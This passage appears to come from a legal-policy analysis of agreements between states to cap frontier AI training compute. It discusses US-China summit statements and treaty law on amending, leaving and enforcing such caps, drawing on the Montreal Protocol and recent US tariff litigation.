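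The United States and China differ on what to call the technology. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respects the wording the United States has adopted. Chinese texts still use "AI".

In November, the US and Chinese accounts differed in substance. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous for major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026),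 attributes a broader remark to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | The countries "established" it; next exchange by November | The countries agreed to establish it; next round in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Both agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents" | Both agreed to set up a channel for "AI-related incidents" |
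| Human control (November) | The presidents agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi said the countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |

### Does any of it bind?

The case for a legal commitment is strongest for the incident channel, because both governments reported agreeing to create it. Separate documents can together record a treaty, and even an unwritten agreement can be binding. But the two governments' statements look like press summaries rather than an exchange of promises. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that at the same summit the governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. They announced no plan to sign anything similar for AI incidents.

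Trump's remarks also suggest that he wanted no new legal duty. On the morning of 24 September, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The channel is therefore better seen as a political commitment.

Even if the understanding were binding, it would require the United States and China to have a channel but not to send any particular message. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would report. In September, Bessent spoke of a mechanism for incidents related to national security. On 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026),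 he described a channel for "serious incidents". The published wording contains neither limit.

The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would sit at each end. Clause 4 of the example agreement does not define a serious incident either, but it sets a 24-hour deadline.

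The statement on military decisions is an even weaker source of legal duty. Bessent was describing what two presidents had said to each other, and a treasury secretary does not have the automatic authority to speak for the country that international law gives a president or foreign minister. In 2006 the International Court of Justice accepted that other ministers can sometimes bind a state on matters within their own field. In that case, a Rwandan justice minister had said that her country would soon withdraw its reservations to human rights treaties. The Court found her statement too vague to bind Rwanda, partly because it gave no timetable. Military decisions are outside the Treasury's field, and Bessent's wording is no more precise than the Rwandan minister's.

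Trump could bind the United States by a public statement, as the French president bound France. But he spoke only of "joint guardrails" and said that the two countries would work together on "reasonable regulations" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Neither phrase identifies anything that the United States must do or stop doing, whereas France had named a specific activity and said when it would end.

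The gap in the Chinese account is more significant when compared with November 2024. After President Biden met Xi in Lima, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was also political, but neither side could later deny having made it, whereas China could say it had never confirmed the part of Bessent's version about military decisions.

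Bessent's words also allow very different practices. An officer who takes five seconds to approve an AI-compiled list of targets is "involved" in the decision. A single shot from an autonomous drone is a military decision but may not be a "major" action. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) adds that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

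Each president could carry out the understanding by giving orders to his own armed forces. It would not require a new licensing law, since it does not concern private laboratories. The US Congress could make such orders harder to reverse, but Frudd reports that two bills on human responsibility in military AI, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, have not passed. Neither country would have a reliable way of knowing whether the other's order existed or whether commanders were following it.

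### Speed and secrecy against weak remedies

The main advantage of these understandings is speed. Japan's rule on chip-making equipment took effect within six months of the Washington talks, and the Dutch rule within eight. By contrast, the Council of Europe's AI convention had one ratification almost 22 months after it opened for signature. The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in 1991 that governments choose informal agreements because they are quick to make, easy to adjust and less public than treaties.

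Secrecy can help an ally join an arrangement that it would find difficult to defend openly. It protected the Netherlands and Japan only partly, because their new export rules were public. China complained at the World Trade Organization that the arrangement lacked transparency, and in July 2023 it announced licensing requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chip-makers use.

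The drawback is that a disappointed government has no legal claim. If state A lets a laboratory exceed a training cap set only by a non-binding understanding, state B can protest or respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that are lawful in any case, such as ending a research programme. B cannot demand reparation or take countermeasures.

Defenders can reply that B loses little, because a court could not undo the training. B's most useful response is to lift its own cap, and under a non-binding understanding it can do that immediately, without proving a breach. Defenders can also argue that governments accept more precise limits when a mistake will not put them in breach of international law. Basel's 8 per cent ratio is an example.

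This reply works best while each side can take back what it has given. If B has already disclosed the locations of its data centres, or held its laboratories back for a year while A's moved ahead, lifting the cap does not restore B's position. A treaty would not restore it either, but would give B a claim to compensation for any financial loss it could prove.

Non-binding understandings also get less scrutiny from legislatures. Congress receives reports of some of them but does not vote on them. Defenders point out that the national rules still go through ordinary procedures. Japan's trade ministry, for instance, invited public comments on its draft order, and the Dutch trade minister wrote to parliament months before the Dutch rule took effect. Those procedures let legislators and companies examine what their own government requires, but not what it received in return. A Dutch member of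 parliament could not learn from the licensing rule whether the United States had promised to spare ASML from tougher American controls.

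## Changing and ending an agreement under each legal basis

A laboratory would notice little difference between a training cap based on a treaty and one based only on matching national rules, because in both cases it deals with its own country's regulator. The legal basis matters when the cap becomes outdated, a new government dislikes it, one side cheats, or a court strikes down the national rule.

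### Lowering the cap

Clause 1 of the example agreement fixes the cap at 10^27 FLOP, but better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Suppose that amount halves every eight months. After two years, a run at the cap would produce a model that would have taken 8 × 10^27 FLOP when the agreement began. To keep excluding models of the same ability, State A and State B would have to lower the cap to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP.

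Under national rules alone, each regulator can change its own cap as quickly as domestic procedure allows. A does not need B's permission, but it cannot require B to follow. A treaty cap is a maximum, so A is just as free to tighten its own rules under a treaty and needs B's agreement only to make the lower cap binding on B.

Lowering a cap set by treaty ordinarily takes an amendment. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can amend a treaty by agreement, but in a treaty with many members an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it. Each government may also need its legislature's approval again, and the new cap may also be too high by the time the last legislature votes.

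The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals has a faster method, which lets its parties "adjust" the limits on chemicals it already covers. A party proposes a change at least six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided that majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries support it. Six months after the official notice, the new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it. In 2007 the parties used this procedure to bring forward the phase-out of one family of refrigerants by ten years.

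The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already controls through an adjustment, which doesn't require ratification, but controlling a new chemical takes an amendment that each state must ratify. In 2016 the parties agreed to add a group of greenhouse gases called HFCs, and the United States ratified that amendment six years later. An AI treaty on this model could quickly lower its FLOP threshold by adjustment, but it would need an amendment to replace FLOP with a measure of what models can do.

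In a treaty between two states, neither can outvote the other, so the procedure saves only a second ratification. Voting matters once other states join. Scher and colleagues would let the thresholds change after their agreement takes effect, and they argue that the agreement is most flexible if few parties have to approve changes. That would speed up changes, but the other members would be accepting limits that the United States and China could rewrite.

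A new limit that binds governments may not bind companies, as *NRDC v. EPA* showed. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that developed countries had to phase out by 2005, except for uses that the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed were critical. In 2004 the parties approved an amount for the United States and attached conditions about using up existing stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had allowed more new production than those conditions permitted. The court ruled for the agency because it regarded the parties' decisions as commitments that governments enforce through negotiation.

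Those decisions were not adjustments, which Congress had provided for in 1990. In the Clean Air Act, Congress defined the protocol to include adjustments and required the agency to speed up its own schedule whenever the protocol's became stricter. A licensing law for AI could likewise require the regulator to adopt any lower cap agreed under the treaty. Without such a requirement, A would have a treaty obligation to B to apply the new cap, but a laboratory in A could still lawfully train up to the old one.

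### A new government wants to leave

If the cap rests on national rules alone, a new government in A owes B neither notice nor an explanation, but it must still follow A's own law. Ending a cap set by statute requires the legislature to repeal it. An American agency that repeals a regulation must give reasons that courts can review. A's legislators and judges can therefore slow the government down, but B cannot.

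If the agreement is a treaty, B has a say in whether A can leave. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a party may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. The example agreement has no withdrawal clause, so Article 56 presumes that A cannot leave unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. If either exception applies, A must still give at least twelve months' notice. A therefore cannot simply release itself, whereas under Jellinek's theory it could.

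A treaty that caps AI training but has no withdrawal clause probably does not imply a right to withdraw, because Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties starts from a presumption against withdrawal. A state that wants to leave could argue that arms control treaties usually let their members leave, so governments expect an exit from any agreement that limits their power. The other party could reply that those treaties have express withdrawal clauses, and that the first state could have asked for one.

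A might instead rely on Article 62, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances, but an election does not qualify. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining duties.

The International Court of Justice applied the rule strictly in 1997, after Hungary tried to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. Hungary cited the fall of communism, the project's declining profitability and new knowledge about the environment. The Court held that these changes had not radically transformed Hungary's duties, and that advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen. A state that cited faster progress in AI to end an agreement would probably fail for the same reason, since anyone who negotiates a training cap expects progress.

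*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests a more promising case for Article 62, in which a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of overtaking its members. That could well undermine the basis of A's consent. But people who design AI treaties already discuss this danger, so A would struggle to argue that it was unforeseen. A's duty would also stay the same, even though performing it had become riskier.

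### Writing an exit into the agreement

A withdrawal clause would be safer for A than either article. Finke surveyed how earlier agreements end, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, including the main treaties on nuclear and biological weapons. These agreements mainly regulate how one state may leave before the treaty has achieved its aim. Several allow this if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised the state's supreme interests. None sets criteria that would void the whole treaty, such as a test for whether the danger has passed.

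States have disagreed about the use of withdrawal clauses. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many members do not recognise its withdrawal.

Finke proposes that an AI agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any such condition involves a compromise between tracking the danger accurately and being easy to verify. Progress in safety research would be a fairly accurate sign that the danger had fallen, but states might dispute whether there had been enough. They would not dispute whether a fixed date had arrived, but the date has no connection with the danger.

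Under Finke's proposal, a state could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which an outsider that was far behind has obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could keep a member bound until after the outsider was ready, leaving it too little time to stay ahead. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements that an earlier study examined.

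The notice period has to protect the state that stays as well as the one that leaves. A data centre with 100,000 chips could reach the cap in about 116 days, so State A could start a training run on the day it gave notice, approach the cap just as its duty ended, and continue to 3 × 10^27. If the notice period were only four months, the treaty would have to forbid a departing member from starting any run that it planned to continue past the cap. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

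### Who can withdraw the United States?

The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In December 1978 President Carter gave notice that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. The treaty allowed either side to leave after a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed the approval of the Senate or of both houses.

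In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without a majority opinion. Four justices thought it raised a political question that courts should not decide. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case premature, because Congress as a whole had not confronted the president. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties alone several times since, though the ruling did not establish that they may. In 2023 Congress passed a law against leaving NATO without the approval of Congress or two thirds of the Senate, and no court has ruled on that law.

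If A is the United States, its president could therefore probably end the duty to B without Congress, as long as international law allowed withdrawal. But the president could not repeal a licensing statute alone, so a laboratory in Texas might remain subject to a cap that the United States no longer had an international duty to maintain. Congress could also repeal the statute while the international duty remained, leaving officials without the power to perform it.

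### The other side cheats

Suppose B discovers that A has secretly completed a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. If the two caps are only matching national rules, B can repeal its cap as quickly as its own law permits, without proving a breach.

If the cap is in a two-party treaty, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets B end or suspend the treaty, in whole or in part, after a "material" breach. A breach is material if the other party repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. A secret run of three times the permitted size is clearly a material breach, but reporting one incident after 30 hours instead of 24 probably is not.

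If A materially breached a treaty with many members, B could not end the whole treaty alone, because every party except A would have to agree. But any innocent party may suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and a training cap is similar, since each state accepts it only because the others do.

Once B has validly suspended clause 1 under Article 60, it has no duty to observe the cap, so its own run above the cap would not be a breach. B could hardly justify such a run as a countermeasure.

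Countermeasures are more useful when B wants to preserve the agreement. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. The United States said it would keep to the treaty's central limits but withheld data and notifications about its own missiles as a countermeasure.

Under a treaty, B also has to be right about the facts and wait for the breach. Hungary ended the Danube treaty in May 1992 because Czechoslovakia was preparing to divert the river. The International Court held that Hungary had acted too early, since the unlawful diversion did not begin until October. By the same reasoning, an undeclared data centre in A would not prove that A had broken the cap, though it would breach clause 2, perhaps seriously. The Vienna Convention requires B to give written notice and, except in cases of special urgency, allow three months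 for objections.

This delay puts B at a disadvantage if A really is cheating, but if B has misread its intelligence, the delay gives A time to produce its records before B lifts its own cap. Matching rules don't provide this time, so a false alarm could end the arrangement within days. Neither legal basis makes a secret run easier to find unless the governments also agree on inspections.

### A court strikes down the national power

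A government can lose the power to carry out an agreement even when neither side wants to leave. This happened to the United States in 2026, in a case about tariffs. In 2025, President Trump had imposed tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports during a national emergency. More than 20 trading partners responded by opening their markets or making deals, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026).

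In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the act does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that a power to "regulate" does not include a power to tax. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, warned that the decision could create uncertainty about the trade deals, but thought that other statutes might justify most of the same tariffs.

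The ruling concerned the president's power under one statute and did not cancel any of the deals. Many were unfinished or weak as legal commitments. Manak points out in *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals* that they give Congress no role and allow constant changes and quick termination. The British text states that it is not legally binding.

In September 2025, the administration had also put the arrangements for carrying out the deals into a separate executive order. *What happens to all the frameworks, deals, and agreements negotiated by USTR* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026) suggests that this helps the administration argue that the deals outlast the tariffs, but finds that their statutory basis remains unresolved.

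### What became of the trade deals

The administration replaced the tariffs using other laws. It first imposed a general tariff of 10 per cent, which could last only 150 days without congressional approval. According to The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026), a trade court held in May that this tariff was also unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. After the tariff expired, the government imposed tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 countries over forced labour.

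On 25 November it proposed further tariffs on 14 economies, which it accuses of excess manufacturing capacity. Many of them would face roughly the rates they had negotiated before the ruling, according to Business Standard's *US trading partners respond to tariffs with anger, protest and diplomacy*. Japan and the European Union would again pay 15 per cent. The rates are not yet in force, as public hearings begin on 25 January 2027.

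Malaysia's changing position shows how unclear the deals' status had become. In October 2025 it signed an agreement that set a 19 per cent tariff. In March 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the court ruling had made the agreement "null and void" (Free Malaysia Today, *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified*, 2026). But RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, noted that neither government had given formal written notice to end it.

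By July the minister was promising to consult members of parliament before deciding on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026). In November, eight months after declaring the pact void, he relied on it when he told reporters that Washington had promised Malaysia the 19 per cent rate and that total tariffs on Malaysia must not exceed that rate (The Straits Times, *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027*).

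Other deals were still incomplete in late November. Indonesia had signed one the day before the Supreme Court's ruling, and Bangladesh had signed one ten days before that, but *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026) reports that neither side had ratified either deal.

Fritz (2026), in *Bilateral Deals Were Built Around Section 232, Not IEEPA*, argues that the commercially important concessions never depended on the emergency-powers act. They came from laws on national security and unfair trade, which the ruling left intact. For example, Japan's deal cut the American tariff on Japanese cars from 25 to 15 per cent under the national security law. This is a good explanation of why trading partners did not abandon their deals, and the government's quick return to similar rates gave them another reason to stay, but Fritz's argument does not show that they felt legally bound.

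### Why a training cap is more vulnerable

In many of the tariff deals, the United States promised to keep its tariffs below a ceiling, and a president can keep that promise without the power to impose tariffs. The ruling mainly removed the threat that had persuaded other countries to make concessions. Under a training cap, however, A promises to restrain its laboratories, and it may be unable to do so if a court takes away its licensing power.

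An American president who used the emergency-powers act to impose a cap would face a serious legal challenge. The act covers transactions involving property in which foreigners have an interest, so it supports a ban on renting chips to a foreign company better than a limit on an American laboratory's use of its own chips. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the principle that Congress must clearly authorise executive decisions of great economic and political importance. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. A licensing law that expressly mentions training compute would avoid both difficulties, though not every constitutional objection.

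Suppose a court in A strikes down the power behind the cap. If A and B only had matching national rules, A owes B nothing, and B has to decide whether to keep its own cap. If they had a treaty in force, A would still owe B the cap, because a state's internal law does not excuse a breach. A would have to find another legal power or pass a new law, and it would be in breach if a laboratory exceeded the cap in the meantime. In both cases, the laboratory could lawfully start its run as soon as the court's decision took effect, unless another national law stopped it.

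### Where the legal basis changes the outcome

| Event | Treaty in force | Matching national rules | Does the legal basis matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap must fall | B must follow once both agree, or once an adjustment procedure sets a lower cap | Each state can lower its own cap, but neither must follow the other | Yes for B's duty; speed depends on the procedures |
| A's new government wants to leave | A needs a right to withdraw or B's consent, and usually has to give notice | A can repeal its rule without giving B notice | Yes, a great deal |
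| A cheats | B can suspend or end the treaty for a material breach, take countermeasures and claim reparation | B can repeal its own rule but has no legal claim | Only partly, since B can lift its cap either way |
| A court strikes down A's licensing power | A still owes B the cap and must find another way to enforce it | A's cap ends and A owes B nothing | Yes for B, but not for the laboratory |

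The table assumes that A and B have brought the treaty into force. Malaysia and its partner had only signed their agreement, and for months it was unclear what either government owed the other. A treaty that lets either party leave on a week's notice would also give B little more time than matching rules would.
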